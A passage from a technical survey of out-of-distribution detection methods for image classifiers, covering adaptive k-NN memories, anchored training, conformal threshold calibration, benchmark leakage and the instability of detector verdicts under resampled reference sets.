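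The larger weight is essential because without it, a stored OOD input can make the detector accept a similar one. Suppose k is 1, the threshold is −1 and the nearest training sample to an OOD input is 1.41 away. The score is −1.41, so the detector rejects the input. If the memory also contains a similar OOD input 0.71 away with a weight of 1, the score rises to −0.71 and the detector accepts the input. With a weight of 10, the score is −7.1 and the detector rejects it.

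On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaODD lowered the average FPR95 from 54.0% for ordinary k-NN to 16.0%. But self-assigned labels can make a detector useless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a different score that treats ID and OOD neighbours separately. Its average FPR95 was 0.9% when they set aside a tenth of the test set as known OOD examples, but 99.8% when the detector had to identify OOD examples itself. They attribute the failure to the lack of OOD examples at the start and to incorrect labels later.

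*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps suspected OOD inputs in a separate dictionary, so they cannot contaminate the ID references. The dictionary has a fixed size and retains the inputs least similar to the training data. The score is an input's similarity to its ID neighbours minus its similarity to its neighbours in the dictionary. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, OODD lowered k-NN's FPR95 from 53.7% to 24.7% on far-OOD inputs, but only from 61.2% to 57.0% on near-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-1K, it did not improve FPR95 for near-OOD inputs.

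If a dictionary meant for OOD inputs is too large, ID inputs will contaminate it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues used 2,048 places for ImageNet. If only 100 OOD inputs arrive, ID inputs will eventually fill at least 1,948 places, and similar ID inputs will then receive lower scores. In their experiments, detection did get worse when a very large dictionary accumulated ID data.

### Testing a detector that changes as it runs

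Test images also need to be separate from references added during deployment. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari found that scoring the reviewed images again pushed AUROC toward 1.0, so they measured improvement on images the inspector never reviewed.

The test also has to measure how many ID inputs the detector still accepts after the updates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images, but after AdaODD had processed the OOD images, it accepted only 93.1%. Its FPR95 of 16.0% is therefore partly due to the detector becoming stricter. With a more cautious rule for storing inputs, it accepted 94.4% of ID images and 30.2% of OOD images. This is still much better than ordinary k-NN, but the improvement is considerably smaller than in the headline result.

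A detector that learns from the test stream also has an unrealistic advantage if the stream contains only OOD inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with ID and OOD images in random order, and the results barely changed. With house numbers as OOD data, for example, FPR95 rose from 2.2% to 2.3%. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tried a stream with 10,000 ID images and only 100 OOD images. AUROC fluctuated over the first few batches when the dictionary started empty, and was most stable when the dictionary started with low-confidence crops of training images.

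The order of the inputs also affects detection. Yang, Zhu and colleagues presented OODD with textures, scenes and house numbers in three different orders, using CIFAR-100 as ID data. FPR95 on house numbers was 8.1% when they came first and 18.7% when they came last, compared with 51.8% without the dictionary. The detector did better with the dictionary in every order, but testing only one order would not have shown how much its performance varied.

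## Training a network to compare inputs with anchors

The detectors described so far use reference samples only after training, and the network processes each image on its own. Anchoring trains the network to compare each input with a reference sample. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) give the network a random training image, the anchor, together with each input. The network predicts the input's label several times with different anchors, and the detector treats disagreement between the predictions as a sign that the input is OOD.

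### From pairs to a score

The method replaces an input x with the pair [c, x − c], where c is the anchor. If a pixel has a brightness of 9, an anchor with a brightness of 2 gives [2, 7] and one with a brightness of 6 gives [6, 3]. Both pairs describe the same pixel, so the network should give the same label for both. For colour images, the first layer needs six input channels instead of three.

During training, the method pairs each image x with an anchor c, which is another image from the same batch. The network learns to predict the label of x with the usual cross-entropy loss, without using the anchor's label. In every fifth batch for CIFAR and every tenth for ImageNet, the method also crops, flips, blurs or recolours the anchor, but still computes x − c from the original anchor.

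At test time, the network predicts with K unaltered anchors, normally five. The detector averages the logits:

H(x) = (1/K) Σₖ f([cₖ, x − cₖ]).

It also passes each logit through the sigmoid function σ, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. It then computes the standard deviation across anchors for each class j and adds up the results:

τ(x) = Σⱼ stdₖ σ(fⱼ([cₖ, x − cₖ])).

This sum serves as a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature makes the class probabilities more equal. Most methods use one temperature for all inputs, but here each input has its own. With N classes, the final score, which Anirudh and Thiagarajan call AMP, is

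S(x) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log softmaxⱼ(H(x)/τ(x)).

The score is lowest, at log N, when all classes are equally probable, and it rises as the prediction becomes more confident. On CIFAR, τ is often so close to zero that dividing by it produces extreme values, so the detector divides by 1 + exp(τ) instead.

Suppose there are two classes and two anchors. The table uses the CIFAR version of the formula:

| Input | Logits, first anchor | Logits, second anchor | Mean logits | τ | Score |
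|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.2, −2.2) | (1.8, −1.8) | (2, −2) | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| B | (5, −5) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) | 1.02 | 0.83 |

For input A, the sigmoid values of the first class are 0.90 and 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The second class has the same standard deviation, so τ is 0.06. For input B, the values are 0.99 and 0.27, and the anchors lead to different labels. The two inputs have the same mean logits, so a score based only on those could not separate them. With AMP, a threshold of 1 accepts A and flags B.

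### Why an anchor might act like a different model

Disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. In *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) built an ensemble in which all networks start from the same weights, but each trains on data with a different constant anchor subtracted. This shift alone makes the networks disagree, especially where training data are missing. Anchoring is meant to reproduce this disagreement with one network.

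Both papers support this with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks. The argument has four steps.

1. As a network's width approaches infinity and its learning rate approaches zero, its trained prediction approaches f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y). Here f₀ is the untrained network, and X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The kernel K measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another.
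2. For a two-layer network with inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the dot product u of the two inputs: K = u(π − arccos u)/2π.
3. Anchoring changes that dot product from xᵢᵀxⱼ to xᵢᵀxⱼ − cᵀ(xᵢ + xⱼ − 2c), so the kernel now depends on the anchor.
4. A Taylor expansion of the arccosine splits the new kernel into the ordinary one and a term that depends on c. Substituting this into the first formula gives a prediction with a fixed part and a part that varies with the anchor.

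For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. The similarity between their pairs is 0.58 when the anchor is (1, 0) and 0.77 when it is (−1, 0). Training on one input would therefore affect the prediction for the other differently under each anchor.

Several of these steps are approximations. Real networks have finite width and many more than two layers. The pairs cannot all have length 1 without rescaling, because their length depends on the anchor. The Taylor expansion is accurate only for small changes, but an anchor is an entire image. The main derivation also uses one anchor for all inputs, but in training each input has its own. Thiagarajan and colleagues show that the dot product has a similar form with separate anchors.

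An anchored network also differs from an ensemble because it has a single set of weights, fitted to pairs with many anchors. Changing the anchor at test time therefore changes the input but not the model. The evidence that the two behave alike is mostly empirical. In a one-dimensional regression with 20 training points, an ensemble of 20 networks and a single anchored network were both most uncertain where there were no training points. Thiagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring consistent predictions makes the single network less diverse than the ensemble.

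The kernel argument shows that predictions can vary with the anchor, but it does not prove that they vary more for OOD inputs. That claim rests on the plausible intuition that training enforces agreement across anchors only on ID images.

### Experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet

Anirudh and Thiagarajan trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested it on six OOD datasets of scenes, textures and house numbers. The average FPR95 figures, in percent, were:

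| ID data | ODIN | Energy | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 48.8 |

The results behind the CIFAR-100 average varied widely between OOD datasets. AMP's FPR95 was 4.2% on cropped LSUN scenes but 81.8% on textures, slightly worse than energy's 79.4%. On Places365, AMP had a better AUROC than energy (85.8% against 75.4%) but a much worse area under the precision-recall curve (69.7% against 93.5%). The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images, so the two methods' figures may come from test sets with different ratios.

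The Mahalanobis distance did at least as well as AMP on far-OOD data. With a ResNet-34 and seven OOD datasets, it had an AUROC of 97.3% for CIFAR-10, and AMP had 97.2%. For CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 24.4%, about half of AMP's 49.7%, though it had the advantage of additional outlier data. The comparison did not include k-NN.

For near-OOD detection, the experimenters used CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, then reversed the roles. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent:

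| Score | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 47.5 / 88.4 | 80.9 / 77.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.4 / 88.2 | 79.8 / 77.5 |
| AMP | 43.5 / 90.2 | 82.5 / 79.9 |

AMP had the best AUROC in both directions, by about two points. But with CIFAR-100 as ID data, it accepted more than four fifths of the OOD images and had a worse FPR95 than the other two scores.

On ImageNet, AMP reached an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 95.5% for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The OOD images in this test were heavily blurred ImageNet validation images. They still showed the training classes, so the test measured detection of covariate shift, not of new classes. When Thiagarajan and colleagues ran the same test using only the disagreement between anchors, the AUROC was 97.5%, so disagreement accounted for much of AMP's performance on this test.

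Resizing can leave artefacts that make OOD images easy to recognise. When Anirudh and Thiagarajan resized LSUN scenes with smoother methods, AMP's FPR95 rose from 7% to 13–14% with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The FPR95 of a competing detector based on correlations between activations rose from 2% to more than 46%. AMP also did better than energy on a semantically coherent benchmark, which sorts images by content instead of by source dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, AMP's FPR95 on this benchmark was 36.8%, compared with 50.0% for energy.

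The ablation, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, is the most revealing experiment. FPR95 hardly changed with the number of anchors, but altering the anchors during training reduced it by a factor of ten:

| Anchors at test time | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered anchors in training | 50.7% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| All five alterations in training | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

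Without the alterations, AMP did worse than the energy score did on an ordinary network (35.6% FPR95 on the same data). The kernel argument covers only unaltered anchors, so it does not explain why AMP worked well with altered ones. The ablation also does not show how much an ordinary network would gain from a comparable change to its training.

### How many anchors, and how varied

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models*, varied the set of images from which training draws its anchors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with anchor sets of 5 to 50,000 images and measured classification accuracy on corrupted test images. Accuracy was about 0.5 to 1 point higher than with standard training, but larger and more varied anchor sets improved it only slightly.

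The choice of anchors at test time also mattered little. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, using one anchor, averaging over ten random anchors, and searching 50 candidates for the best one gave statistically similar accuracies. These experiments measured accuracy, not OOD detection, but the results are consistent with the finding that two anchors, the minimum for a detector that relies on disagreement, work as well as 20.

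Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that the network learns to ignore the anchor. 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion possible pairs, but in 200 passes through the data the network trains on only 10 million of them, less than 1%. It may therefore learn to classify from the difference x − c alone. This is a poor shortcut because different inputs can give the same difference. If the difference in brightness is 3, the input's brightness is 5 when the anchor's is 2, but 9 when the anchor's is 6.

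Reference masking keeps the network from relying on the difference alone. It replaces the anchor with zeros in a fifth of the batches for ImageNet and a quarter for CIFAR. In those batches the difference stays the same, and the network learns to give every class equal probability. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet-18 reached 34.1% accuracy with standard training, 34.8% with anchoring, and 38.7% with anchoring and masking. Masking helped when the anchor set was large. With 50 anchors or fewer, training could already cover most combinations, and frequent masking made the network underfit.

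### Larger networks

The same study trained four transformers on ImageNet-1K with anchoring and masking, using the whole training set as anchors. It tested OOD detection on NINCO and on a far-OOD group of textures and scenes. The AUROC figures, in percent, compare standard training with anchored training:

| Network | Parameters | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, anchored | NINCO, standard | NINCO, anchored |
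|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-T | 28 million | 76.5 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| SwinV2-S | 50 million | 77.1 | 79.6 | 74.7 | 78.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 77.3 | 76.9 | 66.0 | 70.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 75.9 | 78.9 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

Anchoring improved seven of the eight results and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by at most 0.3 points. Larger models did not always improve more; for example, SwinV2-S gained more on NINCO than the larger SwinV2-B.

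Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the energy score for both kinds of training, so these figures show that anchored training can improve a score that does not use disagreement. The figures do not show that AMP works on large networks. The study also did not compare the anchored networks with k-NN or the Mahalanobis distance.

### When the anchors agree on a wrong answer

*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines networks that predict a number instead of a class. In one test, the true function was x², except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it was x² − 20. Because the training data missed part of this dip, the network made considerable errors there even though its predictions varied little between anchors. Low variation between anchors therefore does not guarantee that a prediction is accurate.

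PAGER adds a second check, called reverse anchoring, in which the new input x is the anchor and the network predicts the known value of a training sample r from [x, r − x]. If r's true value is 200 and the network predicts 260, the error is 60. The largest such error over about 100 training samples becomes a second score, which can be computed without a label for x.

The main measure was the share of inputs in the two lowest-risk groups whose errors were actually among the worst 20%. On four one-dimensional functions, disagreement alone gave shares of 6.0%, 5.4%, 14.5% and 11.8%. Adding reverse anchoring lowered them to 5.6%, 0%, 11.6% and 2.4%. Reverse anchoring has no direct equivalent for OOD classes in these experiments, but the problem is similar, since a classifier can assign an unfamiliar object to the same known class with every anchor.

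### Costs compared with distance scores

The main drawback of anchoring is that the network must be retrained, because anchoring changes the input layer and what its inputs mean. k-NN and the Mahalanobis distance can use an existing classifier. In a ResNet-50, the three extra input channels add only about 9,400 weights to roughly 25 million. Retraining is harder to justify because *OpenOOD*, which compared more than 30 methods, found that detectors applied to already trained networks generally outperformed those that require special training.

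Subtracting one graph from another is not straightforward when they have different nodes and connections, so *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes several ways to introduce anchors into graph networks. One introduces them at the stage that combines node embeddings into a single embedding for the graph. This version can start from a pretrained network, which avoids some of the training.

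Each anchor also requires a separate pass through the network. At the speeds Sun and colleagues measured on ImageNet, two sequential passes would take longer than one pass plus a full k-NN search, and five would take more than three times as long. Five CIFAR anchors take up only about 15 kilobytes of storage.

So few anchors are enough because each one only provides another way to present the input to the network, whereas a k-NN reference set has to represent the training data. AMP uses the variation across anchors as its signal. In k-NN detection, variation in the score across resampled reference sets is a source of error.

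The two approaches also fail on different inputs. A distance score embeds the input once and doesn't measure whether the predicted label would change with the anchor, so it can accept an input with inconsistent predictions if that input lies near stored samples. AMP doesn't measure distance, so it can accept an input far from all training data if the network makes the same confident prediction with every anchor.

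## Setting the threshold on held-out samples

A detector's threshold should come from held-out ID images, because the training images look more familiar to the detector than new ones do. Suppose the detector measures the distance to the nearest reference (k = 1), and the network has placed five reference images at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. Five new ID images land at −2, 0.5, 2.2, 3.4 and 6.5, so their distances are 2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.5. Five held-out ID images, which the developer kept out of training, land at −3, 0.7, 1.5, 3.2 and 5. The developer sets the threshold at the largest distance found in one group of images:

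| Images that set the threshold | Largest distance | New ID images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| References, each compared with all five | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| References, each compared with the other four | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| Held-out ID images | 3 | 0 of 5 |

Leaving each reference out of its own comparison removes the zeros, but the network has still been trained to place these particular images close together.

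The self-match matters more when k is small, since with k = 50 it takes up only one of the 50 places. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) describes a detector of unusual user activity that averages the distances to the five nearest stored snapshots. Its threshold is the 99.9th percentile of this average over the training snapshots. Counting each snapshot as its own neighbour would make the threshold at least 20% too low.

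Class averages have the same problem because each training sample pulls the mean and covariance toward itself. Suppose a developer estimates both from 1,000 samples of one Gaussian class with 512-entry embeddings. The squared Mahalanobis distances of those samples average exactly 512, but those of new samples from the same class average about 1,055. With 50,000 training samples, the average for new samples falls to 517. *Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) avoids this bias by estimating the covariance from one half of its held-out data and the threshold from the other half.

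Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested k-NN in 96 combinations of network and data, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of new ID inputs flagged 19.4% when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out data. Some of the networks were pretrained and frozen, so fitting the network to the training data cannot fully explain the excess. Balachandran also rescaled the embeddings using the training data, which may have contributed. Correcting the embeddings' average did not help, but correcting their variance as well removed about 75% of the excess.

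### From the 95% rule to a p-value

The usual threshold accepts 95% of the calibration samples. A conformal p-value makes this rule exact for a finite number of samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it for n calibration samples x₁, …, xₙ as

p(x) = (1 + number of xᵢ with S(xᵢ) ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1).

The count is the number of calibration samples at least as anomalous as x. If the count is two out of 19 samples, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 15%. The detector flags x when p(x) is at most α, the false-alarm rate the developer will tolerate.

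The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Suppose the new input is ID and exchangeable with the 19 calibration samples, meaning that every ordering of the 20 inputs is equally probable, as it is when they are drawn independently from one distribution. If there are no ties, the new input is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is the most anomalous with probability 1/20. The most anomalous input gets the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/(n + 1) for n calibration samples, or 5% with 19 samples and 1% with 99. A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 samples, because with fewer the detector could never flag anything.

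Without the ones added to the counts in the conformal rule, the false-alarm rate is slightly too high. If the threshold accepts exactly 95 of 100 calibration samples, a new ID input falls outside it with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. The conformal rule flags the new input only if it ranks among the five most anomalous of the 101, which gives 5.0%. With 1,000 samples, the uncorrected rate is 5.1%, so the correction matters mainly for small sets. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected threshold and so treats its error rate as approximate.

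### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits only false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the bound by flagging 5% of ID inputs, but it would also flag only 5% of OOD inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) makes the same point about its own detector, where a poorer model of the ID data leads to more missed OOD inputs but no more false alarms.

The bound is also an average over all ID inputs. At α = 5%, the detector could reject every input from a class that supplies 5% of them and still satisfy the bound. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) outlines a remedy but does not test it. The detector computes a separate p-value for each known group of data and flags an input only if all of them are at most α. This keeps the false-alarm rate within each group at or below α, because an ID input is flagged only if its own group's p-value is that low. For ImageNet-1K,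 treating each class as a group would require at least 19,000 calibration images at the same α, and an OOD input would pass if any of its 1,000 p-values exceeded 5%.

Combining detectors can raise the false alarm rate above the level set for each one. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates k-NN, the local outlier factor and a third outlier score to a false alarm rate of 5% each, and its strictest filter accepts an input only if all three do. The paper acknowledges that the individual bounds do not carry over to the combination. If the three detectors raise false alarms on different inputs, the combined rate could reach 15%. Calibrating each at a third of 5% would keep the combined rate within 5%, but this requires at least 59 calibration samples.

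### An unlucky calibration set

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well, while a developer usually has just one. If that set happens to contain few unusual samples, the threshold is too strict for as long as the detector uses it. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting false-alarm rate. For continuous scores it is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For α = 5%, this gives:

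| Calibration samples | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | practically zero |

These figures hold the reference set fixed, and resampling it would add further variation.

A stricter cut-off protects against an unlucky draw of calibration samples. With 99 calibration samples, flagging only inputs with a p-value of at most 2% keeps the true false-alarm rate below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for such a cut-off automatically. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves a similar guarantee for its own procedure, and the bound held in all its tests with CIFAR-10 and house numbers as ID data. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds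 for all cut-offs simultaneously. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%, so flagging an input takes stronger evidence.

Benchmark scores are also estimated from finite samples, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes reporting corrected, more pessimistic versions of AUROC and the false-positive rate. The corrected figures are unlikely to understate the rate of false alarms, though the paper points out that they are not necessarily closer to the truth.

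### Many inputs, one calibration set

If a calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, it skews the p-value of every input that the detector compares with it. The p-values of different ID inputs are therefore correlated, and Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two is 1/(n + 2) for n calibration samples. This is under 0.1% for 1,000 samples, but the effect adds up when a developer combines many p-values.

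Fisher's test, for example, checks whether a batch of m inputs contains any OOD inputs. It adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a cut-off that assumes the p-values are independent. Sharing a calibration set of n inputs multiplies the variance of this sum by about 1 + m/n. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the standard deviation doubles, and a cut-off meant to lie 1.64 standard deviations above the mean lies only 0.82 above it. The test then raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate exceeds 71%.

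Despite this dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. This share can be large even when the false-alarm rate is low. In the earlier example with 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, only about one flagged input in nine was OOD. The procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of ID inputs among them is at most α, on average over calibration sets.

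However, the procedure needs very small p-values. To flag 100 of 10,000 inputs at α = 10%, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration samples. With 99 samples, no p-value can be below 1%, so the procedure must flag either at least 1,000 inputs or none. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) extends this approach by giving inputs different weights.

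### When ID inputs change after calibration

Exchangeability fails if the ID inputs change after deployment, for instance when a factory installs a new camera. *The Geometry Is the Memory* bounds the resulting false-alarm rate by α plus the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If α is 5% and the distance is 2%, the false-alarm rate is at most 7%. But the bound is often useless for images, because two distributions that look alike can still be at the maximum distance of 1.

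Recalibrating on recent inputs would help if the developer knew which of them were ID. Balachandran proves that without labels or further assumptions, no method can fully solve this problem. Suppose the developer tolerates 10% false alarms, and 145 of 1,000 recent inputs score in a range that used to contain 10% of ID inputs. All 1,000 may be ID and the data may have drifted, or 50 may be OOD inputs that look exactly like unusual ID inputs, and the other 95 are the expected 10% of the 950 ID inputs. The scores are identical in both cases. To stay within 10% false alarms in the first case, the detector can flag at most 100 of the 145. In the second case, it will then catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the OOD inputs.

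His own method sets the threshold from the unlabelled inputs and adds a safety margin. In 1,695 tests where the old threshold had become too strict, it flagged 4.2% of ID inputs on average, well below the permitted 10%. In exchange, it lost a median of about a third of the detections that a correctly calibrated threshold would have made.

### Near-duplicates across splits

Held-out images are not held out if the training set contains near-copies of them. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a network on each training set, found the nearest training embedding for every test image, and had one annotator inspect the pairs, starting with the closest. The annotator stopped after 20 consecutive pairs of clearly different images. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a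 duplicate in the training set. Most of these duplicates were versions of the same photograph with changes such as shifted colours or a different crop.

The networks had largely memorised these images. A ResNet-110 misclassified 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images, but only 2.9% of the duplicates. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, error rates rose on average by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but the ranking of the six networks hardly changed. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, has a similar problem, and *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of its test images for being too similar to training images.

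Barz and Denzler studied classification, but their search method is practically a k-NN detector with k = 1, so such a detector would score the duplicates as extremely familiar. This has little effect on the threshold. If 89 of 1,000 calibration images are duplicates and the threshold rejects the 50 most anomalous images, all 50 come from the other 911, so the detector rejects 5.5% of genuinely new images instead of 5%. The effect on AUROC can be larger. If every duplicate scores as more familiar than every OOD image, a true AUROC of 80% on CIFAR-100 becomes 81.8%. The duplicates can't add more than that, but some published differences between detectors are no larger.

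### Settings chosen on OOD test data

ID samples are enough to set a threshold, but not to choose the k that best separates ID from OOD inputs. If an experimenter tries ten values and reports the one that does best on the OOD test set, the result partly reflects luck and partly information that would not be available in deployment. According to Zhang and colleagues, several early papers chose settings on the test samples, including the one that introduced ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis paper by Lee and colleagues. The low FPR95 figures from that period may therefore be optimistic. Sun and colleagues chose k with a separate validation method.

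In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) showed that a classifier trained to tell the ID data from one OOD dataset can do very well on new images from that dataset and still miss other kinds of OOD input. Holding out images from the same OOD dataset is therefore not enough, so their test uses three datasets, one for ID data, one for tuning and one for testing. They average the accuracy over all combinations and recommend that the two OOD datasets share no labels.

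The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues only partly meets this standard. Its OOD validation images do not appear in the test sets, but they come from collections that also supply OOD test images (TinyImageNet for the CIFAR tests and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests). A developer who tunes on them still sees one kind of test input in advance.

Another approach is to tune without any real OOD data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, leave some training classes out, retrain the network on the rest, and treat the missing classes as OOD. They repeat this with different random classes, choose the setting with the best average result, and apply it to the original network. They compared this with two cheaper substitutes for OOD data: random noise and ID images with small adversarial changes. For k-NN on CIFAR-10, the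 choice made a difference of less than 0.1 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, it mattered much more (AUROC in percent):

| Data used to choose k | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.2 | 63.8 | 95.3 |
| Adversarial images | 79.7 | 86.4 | 97.1 |
| Left-out classes | 79.9 | 86.0 | 96.9 |

Noise is so easy to detect that tuning on it may be little help in choosing a k for realistic images. Detectors with more settings depended even more on the tuning data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, one detector with seven parameters had an AUROC of 51.8% on handwritten digits after tuning on noise and 78.7% after tuning on left-out classes. Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with OpenOOD's tuning sets, and the average results for k-NN differed by less than two points. The main drawback of their method is the amount of retraining, which included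 50 different class splits for CIFAR-10.

The developer has to choose k before calibrating, because changing k changes every score. Choosing k on the calibration set would also break the guarantee, since the score would depend on those samples. Strictly, a detector therefore needs four separate sets of ID data, for reference, tuning, calibration and testing.

When data are too scarce for that, the developer can use the cross-conformal method from Hennhöfer and Preisach's *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024). The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts and scores each part with a detector built from the other nine. Every sample then contributes to calibration without being compared with itself. If the network was trained on the same data, the developer must retrain it ten times, but a detector like PatchCore, which uses a network trained on other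 images, needs only ten memory banks.

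## How verdicts change when the reference samples change

A detector compares an input's score with a threshold, and that score depends on which reference samples the developer happened to collect. With a different set, some inputs near the threshold would get the opposite verdict. Lee and Kang measure this effect with "verdict instability", the standard deviation of an input's score across resampled reference sets.

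They analyse a simple relative of the Mahalanobis distance. For a query with embedding z, the score is

s(z) = min over c of ‖z − μ_c‖ + 5 · max(0, τ − ‖z − μ₀‖),

where μ_c is the mean of class c and μ₀ is the mean of the whole reference set. The first term is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. The second is a penalty for queries unusually close to the overall mean, and τ is the distance within which 20% of the reference samples lie. A high score here means that the input is unfamiliar.

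To measure a query's instability, Lee and Kang use the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by redrawing the existing data.

1. From each class's reference samples, draw as many as the class contains, with replacement. A class of 400 still has 400 samples, but about 37% of the originals are missing and others appear more than once.
2. Recompute the means and the query's score.
3. Repeat this 200 times and take the standard deviation of the 200 scores.

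The network, the threshold and the class sizes stay the same throughout, so the result excludes any variation from retraining or recalibration.

### The formula for instability

Most of the instability comes from movement of the nearest class mean. If class c has n_c samples with covariance Σ_c, its mean varies between resampled sets with a covariance of about Σ_c/n_c. Suppose a query lies at distance r from the mean, and the mean moves by a toward the query and by b sideways. The new distance is

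√((r − a)² + b²) ≈ r − a + b²/(2r).

With r = 3, a movement of 0.15 toward the query shortens the distance by 0.15, but the same movement sideways lengthens it by less than 0.004. Sideways movement therefore hardly matters. If u is the direction from the mean to the query, the instability is approximately

T(z) = σ(u)/√n_c, with σ(u)² = uᵀ Σ_c u.

Here σ(u) is the standard deviation of the class along the line through its mean and the query.

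The class in the Mahalanobis example has standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The queries (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a distance of 3 from the class mean, so they have the same score if the penalty is zero. A threshold of 3.2 gives both a margin of 0.2. If the resampled scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance of a reversed verdict is Φ(−margin/T), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

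| Query | Samples in the class | Instability | Chance of a reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 400 | 0.15 | 9% |
| (3, 0) | 100 | 0.30 | 25% |
| (0, 3) | 400 | 0.025 | practically zero |
| (0, 3) | 100 | 0.05 | practically zero |

The full formula adds the variance of the penalty to σ(u)²/n_c before taking the square root. The penalty depends on the overall mean, which changes little because every reference sample contributes to it, but the factor of 5 magnifies the change. In tests with DermaMNIST, a collection of small skin-lesion images, the penalty was zero for 94% of queries but still accounted for 10% to 35% of the total variance, depending on how many classes the reference set included.

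### How well it matches the bootstrap

Lee and Kang computed embeddings with a ViT-B/16 trained by DINO, a self-supervised method, and compared the formula's predictions with the bootstrap results. They report agreement as R², the squared correlation between the two:

| Reference set | Classes | Samples per class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 400 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 400 | 0.820 |
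| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 400 | 0.910 |
| DermaMNIST | 3 | 769–4,693 | 0.974 |
| DermaMNIST | 7 | 80–4,693 | 0.923 |

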